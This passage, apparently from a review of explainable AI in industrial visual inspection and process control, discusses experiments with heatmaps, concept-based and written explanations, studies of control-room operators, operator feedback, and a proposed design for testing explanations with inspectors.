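| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right classifier decisions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
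| Wrong classifier decisions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in balanced accuracy is about 3 to 12 percentage points, so there is clearly a benefit, but its size is uncertain. The difference in time was not statistically significant.

### Where the improvement came from

The classifier's published scores imply that it missed two of the 28 defects and wrongly flagged three of the 172 faultless boards. Each worker therefore had only five wrong decisions to overrule, and the rise from 86.4% to 96.9% in the share overruled amounts to about half a board per worker. The difference was much larger for the 195 right decisions. Workers with the score alone overruled about 13 of them, and workers with heatmaps overruled about three.

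Most of the improvement came from workers no longer contradicting the classifier when it was right. They also accepted fewer of its wrong decisions, so the explanations did more than persuade them to agree with it. Their ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones, measured by d′, rose from about 2.6 to 4.1.

Workers who saw only the classifier's score did worse than the classifier alone. Of the workers who saw heatmaps, 73% did better than the classifier, mainly because they approved faultless boards that it had flagged. On average they rejected fewer than one faultless board each, compared with the classifier's three. They missed about two defective boards each, as many as the classifier did, because they caught nearly all the ones it had missed but approved about 7% of the ones it had correctly flagged.

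The experiment had no group that worked without the classifier, so it can't show whether the score alone helped or hindered the workers. Also, 14% of the boards were defective, a higher share than in normal production. Senoner and colleagues think this hardly affected the comparison because both groups saw the same boards, but the benefit could differ on a line where an inspector sees a defect once an hour.

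### Radiologists with the same kind of help

Senoner and colleagues repeated the design online in 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Classifier alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
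| Right classifier decisions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong classifier decisions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmap made the radiologists more accurate, but only on X-rays without lesions. They wrongly reported a lesion in about 10 of these 43 images, compared with about 14 when they saw the score alone.

They also overruled fewer of the classifier's wrong decisions. This classifier was also wrong on five images, so the drop is about one image for every three radiologists and could well be due to chance. But there is no sign that the heatmap helped them catch errors, and d′ rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9.

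The difference may arise because a worker can check a marked spot on a circuit board at a glance. If the heatmap marks a connector, the worker can compare that spot with the reference photograph and see whether the connector is missing. A radiologist shown a faint patch still has to decide whether it is a lesion, and the highlighting may make it look more like one. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

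The two experiments also differed in other ways. The radiologists' classifier was less accurate, and the radiologists had good reason to be cautious because a missed lesion can be fatal. To test whether ease of verification explains the different results, an experimenter would have to compare defects that are easy and hard to verify, using the same people and the same classifier.

Senoner and colleagues also ran the circuit-board task with online workers who had no experience of it. Heatmaps raised these workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 points for the factory workers. These similar gains are indirect evidence that the heatmaps helped mainly by showing people where to look, and that most people could then see the defect by comparing the two photographs. If the main benefit had been letting experts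 compare the classifier's reasoning with their own knowledge, as the researchers had expected, people without that knowledge should have gained much less.

In this case, a cheap experiment with lay people also gave nearly the same answer as an expensive one with workers. The results may not match as closely for tasks that depend more on expertise, such as telling a crack from a scratch.

### When the mark is in the wrong place

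A heatmap that shows people where to look can also lead them away from a defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld tested this by simulating inspection in a chocolate factory (*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, 2023). They ran two experiments, each with 30 participants from a university's volunteer pool. Each photograph showed a mould of 81 chocolate bars with at most one small fault, and participants had five seconds to decide whether a fault was present.

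Before each photograph, a message told them whether an AI had found a fault. In half the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could put some boxes on an intact bar while the real fault was somewhere else. These are the error rates from the second experiment, which used only fractures, the hardest type of fault to see:

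| What the AI did | Errors with message only | Errors with message and box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a real fault, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault (no box) | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault that did not exist | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault (no box) | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Most boxes were in the right place, so overall errors fell from 24.3% to 12.5%. But when the box was in the wrong place, people missed more than half the faults, even though the message correctly indicated a fault.

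Eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of trials with a misplaced box and 75% of trials without a box. Many apparently checked the marked bar, saw that it was intact and concluded that the whole mould was fine.

At these error rates, boxes would reduce missed faults among those the AI reported if more than about 45% of the boxes were in the right place. A plant could therefore see a large overall benefit but still miss more defects of a rare type than it did without the heatmap, if the heatmap usually marks the wrong spot for that type.

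*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot with a camera that inspects kitchen appliances at the Silverline factory. The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators looked at the component 82% less often, which the paper presents as a reduction in visual workload. That may be a benefit when the AI is right, but in the chocolate experiments people who searched less also missed more faults. In interviews, several Silverline operators said they felt less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

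### Location is part of the answer

The chocolate experiments also show that a mark can help without explaining anything. The researchers placed the boxes by hand, so the boxes could not reflect any classifier's reasons, yet correctly placed boxes removed nearly all the errors. Much of the work in inspection is finding the defect, and a heatmap in the right place helps the inspector find it.

The Siemens result is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of explanation. Suppose a casting has a visible line and the inspector must decide whether it is a crack or a harmless scratch. A heatmap would mark the line in either case. A concept such as "jagged edge", a typical crack shown beside the casting, or a sentence comparing the two possibilities might help, but Senoner and colleagues tested none of these. A list of concepts without locations would be little help to a worker searching a crowded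 circuit board for one missing component.

The Siemens result also doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful. Showing that would require the tests described earlier. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), researchers who classify defects on silicon wafers commonly skip these tests. They train a model, add a heatmap and leave its faithfulness "undefended or asserted qualitatively".

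### Adding a written explanation to the heatmap

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) added text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to a heatmap from the Siemens study, which Feuerriegel had also worked on. In the new study, 128 online participants saw this heatmap and six other displays, such as charts for credit risk and heart attacks, both with and without the text. They rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

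Across the seven displays, the text raised understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26. The circuit board had the largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points. An earlier run with 63 people and text from GPT-4o gave similar results.

Participants did not have to approve or reject the circuit board, so a text that made them trust wrong predictions would have counted as a success. The text about the circuit board also ended by reporting that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could increase readers' trust even if they understood the heatmap no better.

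The text was probably too long for a production line as well. It had six headed parts, including an analogy, while the Siemens workers spent about five seconds on each board. On average, participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, and even that difference may be chance, so many of them may have skimmed it. An inspector might get most of the benefit from one line: *Compare the connector on the left with the reference board.*

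### Concepts and sentences built for inspection

Several groups have built concept-based or written explanations for industrial inspection. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, used a program to find concepts in three classifiers, one for faults in glass-fibre textiles, one for folds and gaps in carbon fibre, and one for damaged or missing solar panels. The program works much like ACE but groups pixels instead of segments. It also estimates how much each concept matters to the classifier.

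The textile classifier made no errors in testing, but it could have relied on the lighting or some other shortcut. Its five most important concepts were punctures, broken threads, missing bindings and two different spacings of the binding thread. An expert confirmed that he would use the same cues. The carbon-fibre concepts also matched what an expert would look for, and they revealed gaps in some images that people had labelled as normal.

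That result is useful to an engineer, who can correct the labels. But an expert's approval mainly shows that the concepts are plausible, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. Posada-Moreno and colleagues also state that the explanations increased experts' trust, but they don't report a measurement of it. These findings don't show whether explanations improve an inspector's decisions about individual parts.

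In *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control*, Müller, März and colleagues (2022) describe a system from the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits that explains its decisions in words. They trained a neural network to mark defects on cast metal parts. A second program measures the size, position and shape of each defect and learns rules that separate tolerable parts from defective ones. The system then turns the rule that applied into a sentence, for example that a part has a large, very elongated defect at the outer rim.

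The user can accept the label and the reason, accept the label but reject the reason, or reject both. The second option is valuable because it lets an inspector report that the system was right for the wrong reason. The system learns the rules in less than ten seconds, so it can update them after each answer.

The sentences are faithful to the rules, but the rules depend on an opaque network to find and outline the defects. The published accuracy of 98% also shows little about inspection, because the researchers chose "more-or-less arbitrarily" which of the 86 training parts to call tolerable. The rules therefore reproduced those choices and not the judgement of experienced inspectors. The paper presents the system as a demonstrator, and a plant would have to supply its own standards before it could test whether the sentences help anyone.

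Newer systems use general-purpose AI models to write the text. *XEdgeAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2024) combines heatmaps with written explanations on a mobile device, for users with no training in AI. The main results in its abstract are that the mobile model is much smaller than the original and still competitive in accuracy. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) combines a classifier of surface defects with heatmaps and AI-written reports. The evaluation it outlines covers the classifier's accuracy, robustness to altered images and confidence. None of these measures involves inspectors.

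Concepts can also improve an inspection system even if no inspector reads them. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) broke down a defect detector's signals into 64 features for each type of product. GPT-5.6 Sol described each feature and classified it as a real defect or a distraction, such as a change in lighting. The researchers then strengthened the defect features and removed the distractions.

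They measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen defective item a higher score than a normal one. AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.886 across 40 types of product, and from 0.607 to 0.660 on three types photographed under changed conditions. The labels therefore captured something real about how the detector behaves. These results do not show whether an inspector would understand the descriptions or make better decisions with them.

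### The closest test of concepts

In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge decisions about industrial products using concepts. Their system, CONVAD, is a concept bottleneck model for finding defective products, with concepts such as "hole" or "surface discontinuity". It shows the most influential concepts beside a heatmap.

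In an online study, 32 participants saw products with the system's prediction and explanation. They judged whether the prediction was correct and whether the explanation was helpful. Stropeni and colleagues called an explanation "effective" if the person found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, and "misleading" if the person found it helpful but judged the prediction wrongly. For comparison, participants also saw explanations from two systems that describe defects in sentences.

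| | Effective | Misleading | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CONVAD (concepts and heatmap) | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV (sentences) | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT (sentences) | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

The low rate of misleading explanations is encouraging, but the rates of "effective" and "misleading" explanations both depend on how often each system was right. If someone called every prediction correct and every explanation helpful, each right prediction would count as "effective" and each wrong one as "misleading". A more accurate system's explanations would then appear better, even if nobody had used them. Reporting results separately for right and wrong predictions would avoid this problem.

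CONVAD also showed a heatmap with its concepts, whereas Anomaly-OV doesn't produce one. Given how much heatmaps helped at Siemens, the heatmap could account for some of CONVAD's lead. In roughly one image in ten, CONVAD's decision comes from the part of the system that makes the heatmap rather than from the concepts, so a list of concepts would be the wrong explanation. Stropeni and colleagues could test what the concepts add by showing a second group the same predictions and heatmaps without the concepts.

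## What goes wrong when explanations are designed for operators?

The participants who judged CONVAD's concepts saw only a product and its explanation. Operators in a control room have to attend to dozens of sensor readings and alarms, as well as their colleagues, and they have their own ways of working out what the process is doing. Researchers have shown prototype explanations to operators at a copper mine, a pulp mill and a power plant in Sweden and Germany. Most of the difficulties they found would have arisen even if the explanations had been perfectly faithful.

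These systems monitored or forecast sensor readings rather than classifying photographs, and their explanations mostly named sensors instead of concepts such as "jagged edge". The results therefore apply to concept-based explanations by analogy. The analogy is fairly close when a display lists sensors with weights, because operators have to know what each name means and why it matters, as they would with concepts.

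### Explanations in the developer's vocabulary

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (2024), Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators, eight from a mine and six from a pulp mill. At the mine, a neural network forecast the results of flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground rock. At the mill, it forecast Kappa, a measure of how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp. The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of past forecasts, a matrix scoring each sensor's influence on the forecast, and graphs of the individual sensors.

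Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed the interviews from the same sessions. Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly thought a high score meant that the sensor's reading would cause a change in the forecast quantity. This interpretation was natural, since operators normally think of the plant as a set of causes and effects, but it left some of them unable to see why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. The reason is probably statistical, since recent values in a slow process are a good guide to the next ones.

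The matrix at the mine also included inputs that exist only in the model, such as the day of the month converted into a number. Operators did not understand why these were there.

Another display used bands to show how accurate past forecasts had been. Some operators thought the bands marked the range in which the process should stay. An operator who made this mistake on shift might adjust a process that was running normally just to keep it within the bands. Even after the researchers explained the bands, participants generally did not use them to judge the forecast.

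The model only made forecasts, but most participants also believed that it adjusted the important variables by itself to improve results, and a few thought it could change the chemical dosing or the cooking conditions directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators were thinking of the automatic control functions they already use, some of which calculate and apply doses. They recommend stating clearly what the model can do. This matters for safety because an operator who expects the model to correct a problem may wait for it to act.

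Technical language is an obvious cause of such misunderstandings, and people in industry say they dislike it. In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) asked 15 professionals to sort cards describing 15 features of a planning and scheduling system by whether each feature would help explainability, hinder it or make no difference. Ten thought technical jargon would hinder it, four thought it would make no difference and one thought it would help. One participant pointed out that some jargon isn't common to the whole company.

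Some operators can also struggle with the plant's own vocabulary. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues labelled signals at the Boxberg power plant in Germany with the industry's standard equipment codes. Experienced control-room operators can read these codes, but young field operators often can't, and the operators asked for plain names.

People may understand the names in an explanation and still not know what to do. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, describes a system that monitors workers' fatigue and identifies maximum heart rate as one of the main predictors. A supervisor knows what a heart rate is, but the dashboard gives no instruction, such as moving a worker to another station. For a casting, "jagged edge beside the left bolt hole" would at least give the inspector something to check.

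### Missing information

Brorsson and colleagues also ran a forward simulation test. They covered a new forecast with paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations by pointing to a position on the paper and saying how far the value would rise or fall.

Only 2 of 7 operators in the pulp process and 2 of 6 in flotation relied on explanations such as the importance scores. (Brorsson and colleagues list six pulp and eight mining operators elsewhere in the paper and don't explain the difference.) The four who used the explanations had shown a better understanding of them earlier in the session. The others looked at the sensors they prioritise in their daily work and judged where the process was heading.

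That was reasonable, since predicting the process from sensors is part of their job. But it means an operator could predict the hidden forecast well without understanding the model at all, which is a problem for forward simulation as a measure of understanding.

The operators' usual method also failed in flotation. All eight struggled to find the information they needed, and the researchers had to ask a series of follow-up questions to discover that the dashboard lacked sensors the operators normally use. Without those questions, the researchers might easily have concluded that the explanations were too complicated.

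One remedy is to add the missing sensors to the display. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that explanations build trust when they refer to variables operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations". If designers presented those variables as the model's reasons, the explanation would be persuasive but unfaithful. They could avoid this by listing the readings under two headings, "used by the model" and "not used by the model". If an inspector relies on a pressure test to find leaks and sees it under the second heading, the inspector knows that the classifier could miss leaks.

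Some operators understood the importance scores but disagreed with how the model weighted the concepts. Such disagreement may be the most useful result an explanation can produce, as when an inspector objects that a classifier relies on the colour of the conveyor, so designers shouldn't treat it as a failure of the explanation.

According to *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021), people who inspect aircraft engine parts take their criteria from written procedures, rules of the field and experience. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from a European research project that also included the mine, mill and power plant studies. It lists what inspectors of electronics need to know about a rejected product: which inspection criterion it failed, which part caused the failure and where the fault is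 visible in the photograph. A heatmap directly shows only where the fault is visible. A concept could show which criterion the product failed, provided that the concept's name matches a criterion in the inspection procedure.

### Why the Boxberg operators liked their explanations

The power plant study shows what operators value in a display that gives them something they lack. Its dashboard used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When something unusual happens, it reproduces the readings less accurately, and the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. The program also adds up the error for each signal, and a ring-shaped chart shows how much each one contributed.

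Dix and colleagues presented the dashboard to operators during a training day in September 2023. They then interviewed five of the operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). The interviewees ranged from trainees to people who had worked there for 40 years.

| Explanation | Why operators found it helpful |
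| --- | --- |
| Signals that contributed most to the anomaly | It helps them decide where to send a field operator |
| Actual trend of a signal beside its expected normal trend | Their current screens don't show this comparison, and making it by hand takes many steps |
| Alarms related to the anomaly | They don't have to search the control system for them |
| Similar anomalies in the past | The log book may already contain a solution |

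Every operator gave the chart of signal contributions the highest rating. The trend comparison rated nearly as high, with most operators calling it "absolutely helpful". Operators also said it was valuable to find the relevant alarms quickly, though the researchers had doubted that showing alarms would add anything because the control system already displays all of them.

All four explanations save time in finding out what is wrong with the plant. None of the operators' reasons were about how the neural network works. Dix and colleagues similarly say that the model and explanation together give operators insight into the state of the process.

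The ratings come from five people who had just seen a presentation by the system's developers. The operators did not have to use the dashboard to tell real anomalies from false ones, so the study can't show whether the dashboard would improve their decisions. The ring chart could also mislead them about causes. If a clogged coal mill reduced the flow further down the line, the flow sensor might deviate most and get the largest share of the ring, even though the field operator needs to go to the mill.

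The ratings also don't cover written explanations, which the researchers added after the workshop, following an idea from the interviews. A template turns the numbers into a short summary. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook describes these summaries as "believed to be valuable", which is an expectation, not a finding. The template calls an anomaly score "very high" if it is above the 75th percentile. If the percentile refers to all detected anomalies, a quarter of them would be "very high", and operators might soon stop taking the phrase seriously.

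### Bad classifier or bad explanation?

Developers usually treat a model and its explanation as two separate programs, either of which can be wrong. According to the EXPLAIN Project, operators often don't make this distinction. A strange explanation may therefore lead them to the wrong conclusion about what needs fixing. These are some of the ways it could happen with the casting classifier:

| Label | Heatmap | What the inspector may conclude | What is actually wrong |
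| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Crack", correct | Marks a shadow, although the classifier used the crack | The casting is sound | The explanation |
| "Crack", correct | Marks the blue conveyor, which the classifier did use | The heatmap is broken | The classifier |
| "Crack", wrong | Marks a scratch, which the classifier mistook for a crack | The heatmap is in the wrong place | The classifier |
| "Crack", wrong | Marks a dark line, although the classifier used the conveyor | Nothing is wrong | Both |

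The first case resembles the misplaced boxes in Müller and colleagues' chocolate-factory experiments, where people apparently treated an error in the box as an error in the AI's message.

The second and third cases matter more for maintenance. In the EXPLAIN Project's study of circuit-board inspection, users suggested that developers could use unclear or incorrect explanations to find images that the model misinterprets, then add those images to the training set. This is a good idea if the explanations are faithful, but retraining the classifier won't fix a fault in the program that draws the heatmaps.

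The EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the model's performance separately from the accuracy of its explanations. Inspectors can help by reporting disagreement with the label separately from disagreement with the reason, as the Fraunhofer system for cast metal parts allows. But when a reason seems odd, they can't tell from the display whether the classifier actually relied on it or the explanation is inaccurate. An engineer has to check, for instance with a removal test.

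The guidebook also advises developers to consider explainability only after the model performs well. Zhang and colleagues report that operators said they would lose trust if forecasts did not match what happened later, and operators may also distrust an unreliable model's explanations. However, explanations can help developers find out why a model performs badly, which is a reason to start earlier. A plant could meet both concerns by giving explanations to engineers and process experts early, and to operators once the model is reliable.

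### Too little time and too many screens

At Boxberg, four or five operators monitor the unit in shifts of 8 to 12 hours. They can have little to do for much of a shift, but the work increases sharply when something goes wrong. An explanation is most useful then, but operators also have the least time to study it. Their screens are already quite full, so they suggested putting the dashboard on a separate screen or calling it up when an alert appears.

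At the mine and the mill, operators could not see all the sensors at once on the dashboard. They had to find one sensor, remember its value at a particular time and scroll to the next. Their usual control systems let them plot several variables in one graph. Operators will probably keep using the old system if a new dashboard makes routine comparisons harder, however good its explanations are.

Designers also have to decide whether to put the explanation inside the normal process display. According to the EXPLAIN Project, an embedded explanation lets operators relate the model's output to what they observe in the process, while a separate one causes less confusion but divides their attention. The operators who mistook accuracy bands for process limits show how that confusion can arise. Embedding seems better for a photograph of a part, because the inspector has to look at the part anyway.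 Control-room displays may need a different colour or frame for anything that describes the model instead of the plant.

### Brief or explorable?

One reason to keep explanations brief is that operators may have little time for them. The Siemens workers whom Senoner and colleagues studied inspected boards so quickly that they had time to glance at a heatmap but not to explore one. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, also warn of "explanation fatigue" when a system keeps repeating explanations that users no longer need. Some of the aerospace professionals interviewed by Morandini and colleagues worried that too much information would overwhelm people.

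However, operators often have questions that a fixed summary can't anticipate. At the mine and the mill, they spent much of their time comparing sensors to make sense of the forecast. Oppermann and colleagues also argue that people who only confirm an AI's decisions may gradually lose the ability to question them or diagnose problems. They want inspectors to actively examine individual results and compare them with their own judgement. Their proposals drew on two years of workshops and interviews with industry but were untested.

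The usual compromise is a summary with details on demand. The operators at the mine and the mill used the importance matrix in roughly this way, to guide which sensors they examined first. This works only if people open the details when they need them, and they have little reason to do so when a label is wrong but looks certain.

Aharari (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, proposes that the program should decide how much to show. The amount of explanation E depends on the model's confidence c and the risk r, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

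E = f(1 − c, r)

E increases as confidence falls and as risk rises. In practice, Aharari suggests three levels, with starting thresholds of 0.90 and 0.60 that a plant can adjust:

| Confidence | Normal risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.90 | Verdict and a few figures | Verdict and a few figures |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.90 | Subtle markings, with details on request | Full evidence, shown automatically |
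| 0.60 or below | Full evidence, shown automatically | Full evidence, shown automatically |

The table shows that the rule doesn't fully match the formula. According to the formula, more risk should always mean more explanation, but risk makes no difference under the rule when confidence is above 0.90. A safety-critical part with a wrong label and a confidence of 0.92 would get the shortest explanation. Bansal and colleagues' confidence-based display had the same weakness.

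A plant could lower the danger by showing inspectors the full evidence for a random sample of confident decisions, especially on high-risk parts. This would take some time, but it would also give them practice in judging the evidence.

Aharari designed two interfaces to illustrate the framework, drawing on field observations and interviews with operators. One is for checking the size and weight of frozen seafood on trays, where the operator confirms each result. The other is for packaged food on a conveyor, where the operator watches and intervenes only when something is wrong. Aharari reports no test of the framework with users, only a plan for future tests that would measure workload, response time, errors and trust. Nobody yet knows whether operators would do better with the framework than with a fixed display.

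### Operators, engineers and certifiers

A single explanation rarely suits everyone who needs one. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) describes a method for explaining the decisions of automatic controllers. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated its explanations, but no operators did. Control theorists valued mathematical rigour, while practitioners wanted to know what to do and how quickly. The average clarity ratings, between 3.38 and 3.52 out of 5 in all three applications, do not show this disagreement.

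The aerospace card-sorting study contains a similar disagreement. Morandini and colleagues conclude that transparency of algorithms is the top priority. But eight of the 15 participants said that it made no difference to explainability, so the high ranking comes only from the seven or fewer who said that it helped. More participants favoured practical support, with 12 saying that error messages with guidance would help and 12 saying the same of help texts.

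All 15 participants were managers or senior experts who sorted descriptions of features without using a system, so their preferences may differ from those of people on the shop floor. In another study, *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI professionals rated a language model's answers about a screw-placing robot, first from a developer's perspective and then from a worker's. In the worker role, their ratings varied more, and they found the length of the answers less appropriate as the questions became more complex. Their ratings in this role may also differ from what workers would say, because they reflect how AI professionals imagine workers' needs.

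Operators also differ from one another. The EXPLAIN Project recommends adjusting explanations to each user's expertise, which would help the young field operator who can't read equipment codes. But at Boxberg, field and control-room operators discuss anomalies in front of the same screens, and the field operators saw no need for their own app. Giving each person a different explanation would make these discussions harder. Adding plain names beside the codes would serve both groups on the same display.

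Certifiers need to reconstruct past decisions. The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output (Article 13) and to have effective human oversight (Article 14). The EXPLAIN Project considers these requirements relevant to many safety-related industrial systems. It also found that inspectors themselves wanted to know who had labelled the training data and when developers had last updated the model.

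None of these studies tested explanations with certifiers. A certifier would probably need a record of the model version, the photograph, the explanation on the screen and the inspector's decision. An inspector has no time to read all that, but the program can store the record and display one line from it. The line and the record should come from the same values, because if a language model wrote the line separately, the plant could have two different reasons for the same rejection.

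### Feedback that nobody uses

Developers want operators to correct the model because plants have few labelled examples of faults, but operators may see little benefit in doing so. *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at a pulp mill where an earlier explainable AI system with a feedback function had failed. Twelve operators helped design a replacement through five interviews, three workshops with two operators each, and three evaluations.

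In the workshops, the researchers showed operators printed designs for rating the model's forecasts. One operator objected, "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI." Another expected to get tired of giving feedback after a while. Operators also wanted to see what their feedback had changed, and Zhang and colleagues heard the same request at the mine and the mill. This is hard to provide because, according to the EXPLAIN Project, retraining a complex model can take hours or days.

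The workshops led to a design that lets operators drag a planned action, or an outside influence such as moisture in the wood chips, into the forecast graph and immediately see how the forecast changes. Developers also learn from this what the operator thinks is affecting the process. The three operators who evaluated a mock-up liked the idea, and one said that they currently "guess a lot".

However, a model that forecasts well can still give wrong answers to what-if questions. Suppose operators usually raise the H-factor, which combines cooking time and temperature, when Kappa is too high. The mill's records would then often show a high H-factor alongside a high Kappa, even though longer or hotter cooking lowers Kappa. A model trained on those records might wrongly predict that raising the H-factor would raise Kappa. The mill would need to check such answers against known effects before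 anyone acted on them. Hashmati and colleagues tested the design in sessions of about 45 minutes with invented scenarios, and they recommend a longer trial to establish whether it is useful.

They also recommend offering both quick and detailed feedback. Quick feedback, such as ticking "higher than expected", takes little effort, so operators may keep giving it, but developers can't learn from it why the forecast was wrong. Operators can explain why in a written comment, which other operators can also learn from later. An inspector with a few seconds per part may only have time to press a button for "wrong label" or "wrong reason", and could write comments during a break in production.

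Feedback can do harm if developers use it without checking it. At Boxberg, operators worried about "chronic dissenters" who would object to every anomaly. If the system were retrained on these objections, it might stop reporting real anomalies. Operators also expected colleagues to leave conflicting notes about the same anomaly, and the next person would have to work out which to believe.

The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook recommends accepting feedback from everyone, because different people notice different problems, but also limiting feedback to qualified users where expertise is crucial. These recommendations conflict, but both can work if everyone may report a problem and an experienced colleague reviews the reports before they affect the model. The reviewer needs paid time for this, or the reports will go unread.

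Hashmati and colleagues propose keeping operators motivated by showing them how the model has improved. The study's participants disliked competitive scores, and those who evaluated the mock-up were sceptical of collecting points. Improvement figures are more useful, provided that they measure how often the model is correct. If a plant instead counts how often the model agrees with its operators, the figure will rise even when the model is learning their mistakes.

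The mill can avoid this because a later measurement of Kappa shows whether the forecast was right. Inspectors seldom learn whether they were right. When one rejects a casting as cracked, the plant may scrap it without finding out whether it was sound. To use inspectors' feedback safely, the plant would have to cut open or X-ray some of the parts on which the inspectors and the classifier disagree.

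## How should a test with operators be designed?

A plant can test its explanations in four steps: a check without people, a few think-aloud sessions, a randomised experiment on photographs, and a trial on shift. Suppose the casting plant's classifier labels each part "cracked" or "sound", and an inspector accepts or overrules the label. The plant wants to know whether to add a typicality display, a written justification or nothing. The main outcome is the error rejection rate. Inspectors must also keep accepting correct labels, because they could raise this rate simply by distrusting every label.

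### Checking the explanations without people

In the first step, an engineer runs the removal test described earlier on about a hundred photographs of parts whose true condition is known. The engineer retouches the feature cited in the explanation in one copy of each photograph, and an uncited area of the same size in another. Photographing some of the parts on a different conveyor can show whether the background affects the classifier's decision without being mentioned in the explanation.

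The plant must choose a pass mark before it sees the results, and research gives only rough guidance on where to set it. Baer and colleagues varied how much of the highlighting on a curve overlapped with the stretch the simulated classifier used. People predicted the classifier less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small inaccuracies in the highlighting may therefore do little harm to readers, though nobody knows whether the same holds for concepts or sentences.

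At this stage, the plant should also count how many of the classifier's known errors come with a false statement that an inspector could check. If hardly any do, the plant can drop the written justifications before taking inspectors off the line for a test. An explanation that fails the removal test should not be used to repair the classifier, but the plant may still test it with inspectors.

### Finding out what the words mean to inspectors

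Next, five to eight inspectors look at the displays and say what they see. Brorsson and colleagues asked control-room operators to do this before anyone had explained the dashboard, and they point out that an introduction could have hidden the gaps in understanding they found. When an operator clicked the wrong thing or went silent over one item for a long time, the researchers asked a follow-up question. They held the sessions outside the control room to comply with safety rules.

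For the castings, the sessions should show whether inspectors can point to the "jagged edge" in a photograph and agree on where it is. They should also show whether the inspection procedure uses another term for it, and whether inspectors misread a typicality of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the part is cracked. The plant can change a confusing word or number and try again with the next inspector.

Think-aloud sessions are a poor way to compare displays, because thinking aloud changes how people behave. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people judge meals while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the explanation that showed similar meals. In the online experiment, where people did the same task silently, 63% preferred the ingredient list. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them.

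Before the think-aloud session, the same inspectors could silently judge about 40 parts with only the classifier's label. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends running a pilot without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply information people lack. It reanalysed an experiment on classifying the sentiment of texts and concluded that the explanations had offered little such information, so it was unsurprising that they did not help. If the plant's inspectors already reject the label "cracked" on most scratches but miss fine cracks labelled "sound", the explanations need to help with the fine cracks. The pilot also gives a first estimate of the error rejection rate and how much it varies between inspectors, which the plant needs to calculate the sample size.

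### Four groups of inspectors

In the main experiment, a computer randomly assigns each inspector to one of four groups, or arms, with experienced and new inspectors spread evenly among them. All inspectors judge the same photographs with the same labels.

| Arm | What inspectors see with the label "cracked" |
| --- | --- |
| Decision alone | Nothing else |
| Typicality display | A typical crack and a typical harmless scratch, with a mark on a scale between them for the new part |
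| Written justification | *This is a crack because it has a dark line and a jagged edge.* |
| Empty justification | *This is a crack because the program found that it belongs in this class.* |

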